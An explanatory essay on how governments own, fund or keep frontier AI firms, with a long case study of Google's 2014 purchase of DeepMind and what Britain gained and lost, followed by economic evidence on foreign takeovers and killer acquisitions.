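# Government ownership, investment and foreign acquisition of frontier AI firms

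## What does it mean for a government to own, fund or keep a frontier AI firm?

A frontier AI firm is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all based in the United States, lead this small group, and the best Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, follow some months behind. Private money funded nearly all of these firms, and for years governments dealt with them mostly as regulators and customers. Now some governments want shares in AI firms, some want to stop foreigners from buying them, and some are considering a laboratory of their own. The American government already owns stakes in companies in other industries. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) puts its holdings at 40 companies, in fields from chips and critical minerals to nuclear energy.

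Owning a firm, funding it and keeping it in the country are separate aims, and a government can achieve any one without the other two. People often confuse these aims in public debate.

The definition of a frontier firm changes as the technology advances. Legislators need a threshold that courts can apply, so they have mostly used the computing power spent on training. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and keeps its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, adds a spending test. Its top tier covers developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Fixed thresholds like these become outdated. Maldonado's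 *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* notes that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when the Biden administration chose the figure in 2023, and cites a projection of more than 200 such models by 2030. Most of those models will be far behind the frontier. For questions of ownership, it works better to define frontier firms relative to their competitors, because governments hope to own or keep firms that are at the front.

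### Why these firms need so much capital

In May 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised $65 billion in one funding round at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money (Anthropic, 2026). The investors got a little under 7% of the firm. A government would have paid about $48 billion for a 5% stake on the same terms.

Frontier AI firms spend most of their money on compute, meaning time on specialised chips in very large data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's finances, estimates that compute took about 70% of Anthropic's spending in 2025, with more going to research and training than to running finished models for customers. Epoch AI attributes only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research compute to the final training runs that produce released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. A firm that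 follows the leaders can spend far less, because it already knows what worked and can skip much of that exploration.

The cost of staying at the leading edge also rises each year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that it grows by a factor of two to three and a half annually, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year. Firms must reserve chips and electricity before the revenue arrives. Around the time of its May funding round, Anthropic signed for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. Amazon also invested $5 billion in the round, so part of the capital came from a company that sells Anthropic its main input. A state that wants to be a significant funder at this level has to invest tens of billions of dollars and be ready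 to do so again.

### Profit, control and jurisdiction

People who say that a country "owns" an AI firm may mean that it receives the profits, that it decides what the firm does, or that the firm must obey its law. An equity stake, a share of a firm's ownership, brings a claim on profits and may also carry votes. Control rights are the power to decide what a firm does, through votes, board seats, vetoes or contracts. Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make its law binding on the firm.

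Suppose a company called Corbel has 1,000 shares and pays out its entire yearly profit of $100 million. A government that holds 50 shares, or 5%, collects $5 million a year. Its other rights depend on Corbel's charter, which sets out the rights attached to each share.

Suppose every share has one vote and the founders hold a majority, with 600 shares. The government then receives income from its shares but loses every vote on which the founders disagree with it.

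If an added clause bars Corbel from selling itself or moving abroad without the government's written consent, the income is still $5 million, but the government can now block either one. It cannot make Corbel train a model, hire anyone or open a laboratory in a poor region. A special share with this kind of veto is usually called a golden share, whatever its size.

The charter could instead give the government's 50 shares 20 votes each and the other 950 shares one vote each. The government would then have 1,000 votes against 950, or 51%, which is enough to pick the board, but it would still collect only $5 million.

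In August 2025 the American government took a passive 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. Under the terms Intel announced, the government gets no board seat and no governance or information rights, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on nearly everything. That agreement makes the board harder to outvote, because almost a tenth of the votes will nearly always side with it. Intel warned other stockholders in a filing that the stake reduces their voting and governance rights, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

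The U.S. government can veto some of U.S. Steel's decisions through a golden share, which the White House made a condition of approving the company's purchase by Japan's Nippon Steel in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to leave Pittsburgh, change its name, close factories or send production abroad. S&P Global quoted a view that the share involved no equity. Within months, President Trump used the share to halt the shutdown of a plant in Granite City, Illinois (Paoli, 2025). He later appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to the board in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025).

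At Anthropic, voting power is not proportional to investment. Its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing includes a single share, held by the seven founders, that carries 50.1% of the total vote, while a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. A government that bought ordinary shares in the offering could hold a very large investment and have almost no say in the company.

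CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* discusses OpenAI's 2026 proposal to give the American government 5% of the company. The percentage alone settled very little about what government ownership would mean. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) therefore asks which such plans spread AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight.

But a government's stake can matter beyond the formal rights it carries. In the same CFR discussion, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby cites a *New York Times* account in which the Commerce Secretary called the heads of other technology companies and urged them to use Intel's chips. Although the shares gave the government no power over Intel, they gave it a motive to use its other powers on Intel's behalf, which competitors may reasonably dislike.

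A state has jurisdiction over a firm that is registered there or has staff or customers there, whether or not the state owns shares in it. The FRONTIER Act would let the US Commerce Secretary suspend the training or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Singapore's state investors, GIC and Temasek, had invested in Anthropic the month before. Their stakes entitled them to a share of Anthropic's future gains but did not secure Singapore's access to the models.

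That episode explains the appeal of sovereign AI, AI capacity that a country can keep using without another state's permission. A sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, can make a country richer from AI without bringing it closer to sovereign AI.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

| Instrument | What the state pays | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Cash, usually on a small scale | Research and trained people, with no say in the firm |
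| Public computing time | The cost of machines, power and staff | Influence over which projects go ahead |
| Purchasing contract | The price of the product | The product, and a hold on the supplier while the contract runs |
| Minority shares | The share price, or a grant exchanged for shares | Part of the profits, and votes if the shares carry them |
| Golden share | Little or no cash, often approval of a deal | A veto over named decisions |
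| Investment screening | Officials' time, and the investors it puts off | Power to block a foreign investor or set conditions |
| Public laboratory | All the costs, every year | Ownership of the results and a say in the research |
| Full nationalisation | Compensation to the owners, then all the costs | Profits and control, minus the staff who leave |

The case for grants rests on spillovers, which are benefits from research or a firm's presence that reach people who did not pay for them. Public computing time works similarly. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but PolicyRisk notes that this part of the law operates only if the legislature funds it.

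The table's order is rough, and governments combine its entries. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) describes a deal between the US Defense Department and MP Materials, a mining company. The department took stock and warrants (options to buy shares at a set price) amounting to 15% of the company, guaranteed a minimum price for some of its rare earths and promised to buy its magnets. The price guarantee and the promise to buy probably did more than the shares to determine what the company would mine and make.

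A move down the table can even reduce the state's control over a firm. The American government bought its Intel stake with $8.9 billion that it had already awarded the company but not yet paid out. Part of that money had come with obligations to build factories in the United States. Harrell reports that the deal released Intel from those obligations as far as the law allowed, apart from some commitments to the Defense Department. The government thus gave up some control in exchange for a claim on profits. Whether that was a good trade depends on whether Intel could have met the obligations, which Harrell doubts.

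Governments can hold minority shares in several ways. Government venture capital is public money invested in young firms in return for shares. In the American debate of 2026, a "public wealth fund" means a fund that would hold AI shares on behalf of citizens. The CIA's In-Q-Tel looks like government venture capital but is legally an independent charity. It is funded by government grants and invests in its own name, so the government is not a shareholder in the companies it backs.

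Investment screening is government review of foreign investments, with power to block them or attach conditions. In the United States, an interagency committee called CFIUS reviews these investments and may negotiate terms that reduce a risk to national security. The U.S. Steel golden share came out of such a negotiation. Harrell notes that the statute does not let the government force a company to hand over a share like that, since the parties can always abandon the deal. Screening gives the government strong power over foreign buyers, but it cannot stop a domestic buyer or rescue a firm that has run out of money.

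A private company can run a public laboratory. Sandia, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, works for the Department of Energy, but a subsidiary of the industrial company Honeywell manages and operates it under contract, according to the acknowledgements in *AI Sovereignty* (2026). An AI laboratory could likewise have public funding and private managers.

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private firm to state ownership and control. It need not be permanent. After the 2008 crisis, the American government owned about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors, by CFR's figures, and it had sold both holdings within about five years. Soft nationalisation means growing state control over a firm through contracts, regulation or a partial stake, without full ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on what a single state-led AI effort would require,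 describes an extreme version. The president might use emergency production law to direct so much computing power to a government project that private firms, though still owned by their shareholders, could no longer train frontier models.

### A sale, a stake and a listing abroad

Corbel could instead be a British firm with no government shareholder. If an American company buys all 1,000 shares, it receives the whole $100 million a year and appoints the board. This is a foreign acquisition. British law still applies to the offices and staff in Britain, but American law applies to the new parent, which can move the research, the models or the best people abroad. If the purchase happens before the firm has grown, it is an early sale, and the buyer gains from the later growth. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 is the usual example.

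If an American fund buys 200 shares instead, it is making a foreign minority investment. The fund receives $20 million a year, the founders can stay in charge, and if the shares are newly issued, Corbel gets money to spend at home. The contract terms matter because a board seat, a right to technical information or a veto over the next sale can give a 20% holder much of what an acquirer would want. A holder with none of these is in roughly the same position as the US government at Intel.

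A firm that lists on a foreign stock exchange may have no dominant buyer. Corbel sells shares to the public in New York, and thousands of people and funds each hold a few. It remains a British company unless it also moves its registration, and the founders can keep control through shares with extra votes. American securities law now applies to it too, mainly requiring it to disclose information. Disclosure duties have real effects wherever a firm lists. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. A listing can still lead to a later sale, because a bidder can buy up traded shares more easily.

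The five firms below come up often in arguments about ownership. Two of them are "frontier" firms only in a loose sense. Manus builds AI agents largely on other companies' models, and Cohere, in Toronto, trains models for business customers, but its models do not compete with the largest ones.

| Firm | Owner | Holder of control | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet | British for the London company, American for its parent |
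| Manus | Meta under the 2025 sale, which China has ordered the parties to undo | Meta under the sale, the earlier owners under the order | Singaporean, with China asserting its own law over the sale |
| DeepSeek | Mainly its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Liang | Chinese |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, staff and other investors | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that appoints the board | American |
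| Cohere | Private investors, Canadian and foreign | Its founders and board | Canadian |

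## What did Britain lose and gain when Google bought DeepMind?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, and hired researchers from Britain's best universities. The company became known for reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. Its best-known early program, DQN, learned to play Atari video games this way. DeepMind had almost nothing to sell, and its first investors came from Silicon Valley and Hong Kong, according to Hogarth's *AI Nationalism*, a 2018 essay that reopened the argument about the company's sale.

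### The sale

By January 2014 DeepMind was short of money. Its venture capital backers had gone back on funding commitments, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026). Venture funds usually want their money back within several years, and AGI research had no set date for returns. Facebook also wanted the company, but Google won (Efrati, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, 2014). Google paid about £400 million, or roughly $650 million at the time.

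Nobody knew then how much the technology would be worth. DeepMind had its Atari results, but AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, was still two years away. Analysts told Fortune (2014) that they could not tell whether AI would raise Google's profits. One of them, Jan Dawson, doubted anyone would ever be able to trace a particular product to it.

No competition authority reviewed the purchase. At the time, British merger law applied if the target's turnover in Britain was above £70 million, or if the two firms together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service. DeepMind had hardly any revenue and overlapped with Google in hardly any market. The European Union's thresholds also depended on turnover. Ministers could intervene on national security grounds, but most deals had to meet one of the British tests first. Ministers got a broader power in 2021. A young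 AI firm can be valuable years before it has much revenue, so rules based on turnover will tend to miss early acquisitions.

The government made no formal statement on the sale, according to the AI Now Institute, an American research group that has studied British AI policy. DeepMind appears once in Parliament's record for 2014, in a House of Lords debate on research spending in July, months after the deal closed. Ministers who considered AI at all saw it as part of the "digital economy". The government gave far more attention to large, familiar companies. When the American drugmaker Pfizer tried to buy AstraZeneca that year, its executives went to Downing Street with promises to protect British interests, according to *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a Bloomberg opinion column in ThePrint.

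### What the founders asked for

At the founders' request, Google agreed to set up an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology. The founders also wanted to keep their work out of military use. Suleyman pressed hardest for an ethics and safety board, according to *Book review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

DeepMind's managers later spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal status. The options included a partial spin-out and a structure like those used by non-profit groups. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

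The military condition did not last either. After a staff revolt over a defence contract, Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025, and in April 2026 it signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a protest letter, and in May a group of DeepMind staff in London began campaigning for union recognition, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

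These efforts failed because Alphabet owned the whole company, so the founders had no votes, and no outside body held a veto on their behalf. They could threaten to leave, but that gave them influence only while Google found them hard to replace. The British government had even less to bargain with, since it had asked for nothing in 2014.

Google gave DeepMind unusual independence for most of a decade. Smith, writing for the technology site Sifted, described a laboratory with its parent's money and hardware and the freedom to do research with no obvious commercial use. Some parts of DeepMind moved to America earlier. Its health business, which worked with British hospitals, became part of a new US-based unit, according to Freshfields' *DeepMind Health Joins Google Health*.

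### From the 2023 merger to August 2026

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. He later explained the merger mostly in terms of computing power, telling Fortune (2026) that even Google did not have enough for two frontier projects.

The merger left DeepMind less separate from Google but gave its London leadership much more to run. For about three years, a British founder in London directed most of the AI research at one of the world's largest companies. ThePrint calls the result a US takeover from the outside and a British one from the inside. But researchers still worked on two continents, which slowed decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

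On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, and nobody replaced him in that role. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has worked at DeepMind for 13 years, took over Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. He is a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu had already moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

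Many people saw this as the end of London's control. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving to Mountain View and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. One called it a small step in a trend already under way. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding project, had also moved from Britain to California. *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*, a Chinese account by 鲍 that draws on *Financial Times* reporting, reports that Kavukcuoglu now works at a desk next to Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. It also describes senior executives who thought Hassabis paid too little attention to commercial needs, and an internal dispute over his decision to give AlphaFold away. A person close to Google denied any such tension.

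Hassabis gave a different explanation. In Pichai and Hassabis's messages to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis writes that he wanted time for "the big picture", and Pichai writes that they had long been discussing such a role. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people who know his thinking, who said that nobody had forced him out and that he had never got much satisfaction from being a technology executive. Google also disputes that power is leaving London. Its spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay there and that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

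Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, sets out the competing accounts of why Hassabis stepped back. His motives matter little for Britain, because even though he may well have wanted to step back, the job still went to California. If DeepMind had been an independent London company, its own board would have chosen his successor, most likely someone in London. At Alphabet the choice was Pichai's, and he had good business reasons to want the head of Gemini nearby. Google was behind its rivals on coding and had missed several release dates for its next large model.

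### What Britain gained

Britain's main gain was a well-funded laboratory in London during years when nobody else was offering to pay for one. According to the AI Now Institute, DeepMind cited access to computing power as a reason for selling. DeepMind reportedly spent $160 million in 2016 alone, according to Hogarth, and Alphabet later wrote off about $1.5 billion that DeepMind owed it. A venture fund would have found it very hard to wait that long for a return.

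Some of DeepMind's research benefited biologists everywhere, including those in Britain. AlphaFold, which DeepMind released free of charge, predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Working out the shape of a single protein in the laboratory can take months. AlphaFold won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. This is a large spillover in the sense used earlier, but Britain would have received most of it wherever the laboratory had been.

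The jobs were more local. DeepMind is still based in King's Cross, and Google has just opened a new office for it. Skilled researchers in one place attract other employers, and some of them start companies. David Silver, one of DeepMind's best-known scientists, left in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Simon Bouton, a long-serving executive, was planning to join CuspAI, a London start-up, according to The Straits Times. But people who leave DeepMind do not always join British firms. Jumper and two other AlphaFold veterans went to Anthropic.

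British AI depends heavily on DeepMind. Britain received 7.2% of citations to the hundred leading recent AI papers, but only 1.9% without DeepMind, according to figures the AI Now Institute quotes from the *Financial Times*. Supporters of the sale can reasonably point to the 7.2%, since Google's money paid for much of that research, but such dependence on one company is a fair reason to worry about where Google chooses to put the work next.

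Only part of this is due to the sale, because DeepMind already had its founders and first results when Google bought it. The gain from the sale is the difference between what DeepMind did with Google's money and what it would have done without it.

### What Britain gave up

Britain's clearest loss was control over DeepMind's decisions. People in London ran the company until 2026, but only with Alphabet's permission. The column in ThePrint also treats the location of the top job as a question of economic policy, because executive jobs tend to bring other well-paid jobs with them. Companies sometimes promise to protect jobs or headquarters when they buy a British firm, as SoftBank did when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016. The government never obtained such a promise for DeepMind, though the column warns that these promises usually expire or leave room for evasion.

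The tax loss is harder to judge. DeepMind earns most of its revenue from other Alphabet companies, which pay it for research. Its taxable profit in Britain therefore depends on the prices Alphabet companies charge each other. Alphabet, in California, owns the intellectual property, and profits from products built on it can be recorded outside Britain. An independent DeepMind would have paid British tax on its own profits, but it might not have made any for a very long time. Its staff would have paid income tax in either case.

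People who say that Britain lost a giant usually mean that it missed out on the growth in DeepMind's value. Alphabet was worth about $400 billion when it bought DeepMind and is now worth about $4.4 trillion. ThePrint points out that if DeepMind accounted for only 1% of that, or $44 billion, it would rank in the top quarter of the FTSE 100, the index of London's largest listed companies.

That number is an illustration. Nobody has measured DeepMind's share of Alphabet's value, and it would be hard to measure because DeepMind's research goes into search, advertising, cloud services and the Gemini app, all of which depend on many other things. A share of 0.5% would be worth $22 billion, and a share of 5% would be worth $220 billion.

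The comparison also leaves out what the sellers could have done with the money. Alphabet's market value has risen about elevenfold since the sale, so the $650 million would now be worth about $7 billion if the sellers had put it all into Alphabet shares. The first $7 billion of any DeepMind valuation therefore isn't really a loss to the sellers, provided they reinvested. The remaining $37 billion in the 1% case is still a large sum, but Alphabet spent billions of its own on DeepMind to create that value, and an independent company would have had to raise that money elsewhere.

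It would have got them by selling shares. Suppose DeepMind had raised money four times and sold 20% of itself to new investors each time. The original owners would have kept about 41% of the company, worth $18 billion if the company was valued at $44 billion. Some of those owners were in California and Hong Kong, and many of the new investors would also have been foreign. Britain would have received the part belonging to British founders, staff and funds, plus any tax on their gains. The total could easily have been below $10 billion.

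Still, $44 billion is not an upper limit. Anthropic, founded only in 2021, is valued at $965 billion, more than twenty times as much. DeepMind had an eleven-year head start on Anthropic and arguably the best research staff in the world. If an independent DeepMind had done as well, the loss to Britain would be enormous by any method of counting. I would not put the chance of that at zero, and even a small chance of a company that size is worth a lot.

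### Could DeepMind have stayed independent?

Hogarth criticises the sale but concedes that DeepMind would have struggled to fund a similar plan alone. He estimates that it would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 with no revenue. Investors were making bets like that by 2018, but he thinks it "would have been a tall order" in 2014, before SoftBank's Vision Fund and the very large funding rounds that followed. Investors had just broken their commitments to DeepMind, which is good evidence for his view.

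The British state could have paid half a billion dollars for DeepMind, but that is well over half of the £600 million that the government promised in 2018 for its entire AI plan. Ministers would have had to risk that much on one company four years before they were willing to spend that sort of money on the whole field. The coalition government was also cutting departmental budgets at the time.

After 2018 the sums grew much larger. Google alone plans to spend as much as $205 billion on capital investment in 2026. If Google could not supply two frontier projects, as Hassabis's remark about the 2023 merger suggests, a stand-alone British company would have struggled to supply one from its own resources. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) notes that the sale gave DeepMind a parent with abundant cash, while OpenAI and Anthropic still have to raise money.

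OpenAI and Anthropic raised money by selling minority stakes to investors and large cloud companies, and no single buyer took them over. DeepMind might have done the same if it had survived its first few years, perhaps with a minority investment from Google itself. An independent DeepMind would therefore most likely have had its headquarters and board in London, mostly foreign shareholders, and American data centres. Britain would have kept the top jobs and perhaps gained a stock-market listing, but the firm would still have depended on the United States.

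Without the sale, DeepMind might have run out of money in 2015 and lost its best researchers one at a time to jobs in California, and AlphaFold might have come later or from somebody else. The evidence from 2014 makes this at least as plausible as the success story, but people who compare the £400 million price with today's valuations tend to leave it out.

### Hogarth's question and Clegg's answer

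Hogarth, a British investor, asked in 2018 whether the government should have blocked the sale, and whether it should reverse it and make DeepMind independent again. He predicted that governments would come to treat AI as a strategic resource, and would increasingly block foreign takeovers and even nationalise firms. He praised Google as a parent and accepted that selling was probably the most ambitious path open to the founders, but he found it "hard to believe" that Britain would not be better off with an independent DeepMind. He saw national protection as a stage on the way to his long-term hope, an international non-profit that would develop AI as a public good.

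In his account, neither main party wanted to discuss it. Conservative MPs brought up British Leyland, the carmaker the state rescued at great cost in the 1970s, and Labour's leaders were more interested in the railways.

Neither Nick Clegg, then deputy prime minister, nor Vince Cable, the business secretary, objected to the sale. In April 2026 Clegg said he did not regret it, according to *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution* (Dunn, 2026). He said that he respected the founders' decision and that America had offered them the quickest route to capital and computing power. He was also pleased that DeepMind had kept its headquarters in Britain, which he thought kept its "intellectual capital" in London. Clegg is not a neutral judge, because he worked at Facebook from 2018 to 2025 and became its most senior lobbyist. In the same interview, he said that Britain's dependence on American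 technology is incompatible with basic sovereignty.

His argument about money is strong, and Hogarth mostly agrees with it. His argument about London looks weaker now, because daily control of DeepMind passed to an executive in California less than four months after the interview. Most of the researchers are still in London, but an owner can move them, or lose them to a competitor, without asking the British government.

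If the government had blocked the sale in 2014, DeepMind would have lost Google's money. The government would have needed to find other investors or fund the research itself, and there is no sign that it was ready to do either. When Hogarth considered reversing the sale in 2018, he wondered whether Google would want $5 billion, $10 billion or $50 billion, and doubted that it would sell to a rival at almost any price. The top of that range was close to Britain's annual defence budget, which he put at £45 billion. Even if the state had bought the laboratory, the staff could have resigned the next day, and the computers would still have belonged to Google.

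The government could have attached conditions to the sale if it had held the legal power and thought to ask. A golden share might have stopped Google from closing the London laboratory or moving its headquarters. It probably would not have prevented what happened in August 2026, since Google closed nothing and Hassabis kept his London office. Preventing that would have required terms on who runs the main research programme and where that person works. Google might have refused those terms, leaving DeepMind to rely again on the investors who had let it down.

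The AI Now Institute objects to how both sides frame the debate. It argues that the wish for a national champion in an AI "arms race" has led British policy into a dead end, because policymakers measure success by frontier research and neglect how the rest of the economy uses AI. This usefully corrects the idea that one sale decided Britain's prospects. The sale still mattered, though, because few other British companies have had a comparable chance of becoming a frontier firm.

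## What does a country gain or lose economically when a foreign buyer takes a technology firm?

When a foreign company buys a domestic one, the country receives money in exchange for a claim on the firm's future profits. If the price is fair, the two are worth the same on the day of the sale. Suppose Corbel, the imaginary British firm from earlier, has a one in ten chance of growing to £10 billion and will otherwise become worthless. A fair price is then £1 billion. Nine times out of ten, Corbel's owners will have received £1 billion for a firm that goes on to fail, and hardly anyone will remember the deal. But if Corbel succeeds, the sale will look like a national blunder even though the price was fair.

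A firm's growth after its sale is weak evidence that the country lost by selling. Critics of a sale have to show that the owners sold for too little, or that the price left out something that mattered to the country, such as future jobs and taxes or the effect on customers and rivals. Defenders of open markets also rely on benefits outside the price, mainly what the buyer does for the firm and what the sellers do with the money.

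### Capital, customers and skill

A multinational can usually raise money more cheaply than a start-up, and it already has customers in many countries and managers who have run large operations. Foreign-owned firms generally outperform domestic ones, but that could be because foreign buyers choose firms that are already performing well.

*Innovation and Foreign Ownership* (Guadalupe, Kuzmina and Thomas, 2012) tried to find out whether foreign-owned firms perform better because buyers choose stronger firms or because firms improve after the purchase. It followed about 2,800 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2006, of which 165 passed into foreign ownership. A firm in the top quarter by sales was about 15 percentage points more likely to get a foreign owner than one in the bottom quarter. The study also compared each firm before and after its purchase, and some tests reweighted the firms to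 allow for their different chances of attracting a buyer. After a foreign purchase, sales rose by 18% and output per worker by 11%. According to VoxEU's summary of the research, *Innovation and foreign ownership*, up to two-thirds of the performance gap between foreign-owned and domestic firms came from buyers' choice of firms, and the remaining third from changes after the purchase.

The newly foreign-owned firms mostly changed how they made things, usually by buying new machines and reorganising production at the same time. The evidence on new products is much weaker, because the estimated effect shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers allowed for differences between firms. Most of the extra innovation came from firms that exported through their new parent, so access to customers seems to have mattered a lot.

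I would not apply the 18% and 11% figures to an AI laboratory. A laboratory produces new research, and the Spanish evidence is least convincing on the outcomes closest to that. A laboratory can also move more easily than a factory, and a survey of Spanish manufacturers does not cover work that has left Spain. The mechanism applies better than the figures do, since Google gave DeepMind computing power and, later, products with billions of users, much as foreign parents gave Spanish manufacturers an export network.

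The findings vary by country, even for manufacturing. Guadalupe and colleagues cite research on Indonesia that found higher investment, employment and wages under foreign ownership, and research on Germany that found no increase in innovation.

Critics of takeovers can argue that a start-up doesn't need a new owner, because it can sign a distribution contract with a foreign company or sell it a minority stake. Apple, for example, invested in the chip designer Arm when Arm was new and was one of its first important customers, but did not take it over. Such arrangements work when the foreign company is willing to share the gains. If the project needs billions of dollars and has no revenue, the investor may insist on control.

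### What the sellers do with the money

People who start or fund a company want a way to sell their shares. If the state rules out foreign buyers, the likely sale price falls, and fewer people will risk starting or funding one. Britain has few large technology companies that could buy start-ups instead.

*Who Owns the Cambridge Phenomenon?* (Garnsey and Mohr, 2016) has the closest evidence on firms like DeepMind. It covers high-technology firms around Cambridge between 1988 and 2008. Foreign companies made 46% of the acquisitions, and American companies alone made 34%. Among firms that came out of the university and had a known sale price, American buyers made all six of the deals above $500 million, so a ban on foreign buyers would have removed the highest bidders. For 17 fast-growing firms with venture capital, the sale price averaged nine times the total investment.

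Blocking only a handful of sales could still hurt venture funds, even if most founders never noticed, because the funds earn most of their profit from a few companies, and those are the ones a government would want to keep. A stock market flotation can replace a sale, but only if investors there will pay a similar price. A veto does much less damage if founders can still float the company or sell minority stakes.

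Sellers may also reinvest at home. Garnsey and Mohr identified 27 people who had started three or more companies in the area, and employment in those companies grew rapidly from the mid-1990s. This suggests some reinvestment, but the researchers could not trace who received the money from each sale, and part of that money goes to investors abroad. Most new companies also never grow as large as the one their founder sold, and those that do need many years.

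### Headquarters, jobs and tax

Garnsey and Mohr had employment figures for 147 Cambridge firms from before and after each was sold. Average job growth fell from 13% in the three years before the sale to 1% in the three years after. Among 35 firms that had been growing fast, it fell from 19% to 9%. Profits grew faster after the sale in the 18 firms that reported them, as one would expect if buyers cut staff whose work they could do elsewhere.

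These poor results are weak evidence about foreign takeovers in particular, because more than half of the buyers were British. The study also had no comparison group of similar firms that stayed independent, which matters because young firms tend to grow more slowly as they get bigger. Garnsey and Mohr accept that some of the acquired firms would have failed without a buyer.

A foreign parent may also lose interest in its new subsidiary's next projects. *Selling less of the family silver* (Connell and Reddy, 2024), a report from Cambridge's Centre for Business Research, describes a common sequence in which the buyer absorbs the firm and gives its chief executive a business development job at head office. The executive then finds that the parent will rarely back a new line of business unless it is expected to add 10% to 15% to revenue and profit fairly soon. A small independent company would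 have been happy with a much smaller product. At present this worry applies more to an AI laboratory's side projects than to its main models, which large technology companies are funding heavily.

The tax argument against foreign takeovers is weaker than people often assume, because a company that earns profits in Britain owes British corporation tax on them wherever its shareholders live. The dividends and the rise in the share price do go abroad. Some of the British shareholders would have been pension funds, which pay no tax on such gains anyway, although their members would have been richer. The larger danger is that jobs move abroad and Britain loses the income tax on them, or that the parent books the profits in another country, as may happen with DeepMind.

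A 2025 House of Lords report warned that Britain could become an "incubator economy" whose young firms move abroad to grow, taking jobs and tax receipts with them. The report cites Connell and Reddy's work, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, so it should not count as independent evidence for their view.

### Lost competitors and lost suppliers

A takeover can also hurt people who have no part in the deal. Suppose an incumbent earns £100 million from the only drug for a disease, and a start-up has a rival drug that needs another £20 million of development. Once on sale, the new drug would earn the start-up £60 million and cut the incumbent's profit to £50 million. The start-up would finish the drug, because it would make £40 million after development costs. If the incumbent owned both drugs, they would earn £110 million together, only £10 million more than it earns now, so it would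 not spend the £20 million. But it would pay £45 million to buy the start-up and shelve the drug, because that would leave it with £55 million instead of £50 million. The start-up's owners would also gain, receiving £45 million instead of £40 million, but patients would not get the new drug.

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looked for this behaviour in more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. It counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or drug project that treated the same kind of condition by the same biological mechanism. Projects bought in overlapping purchases were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than projects bought by companies with no overlap. The drop was concentrated where there were few competing drugs and where the buyer's patent had a long time to run, as the theory predicts. Overlapping deals also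 clustered just below the value at which companies must notify the US competition authorities.

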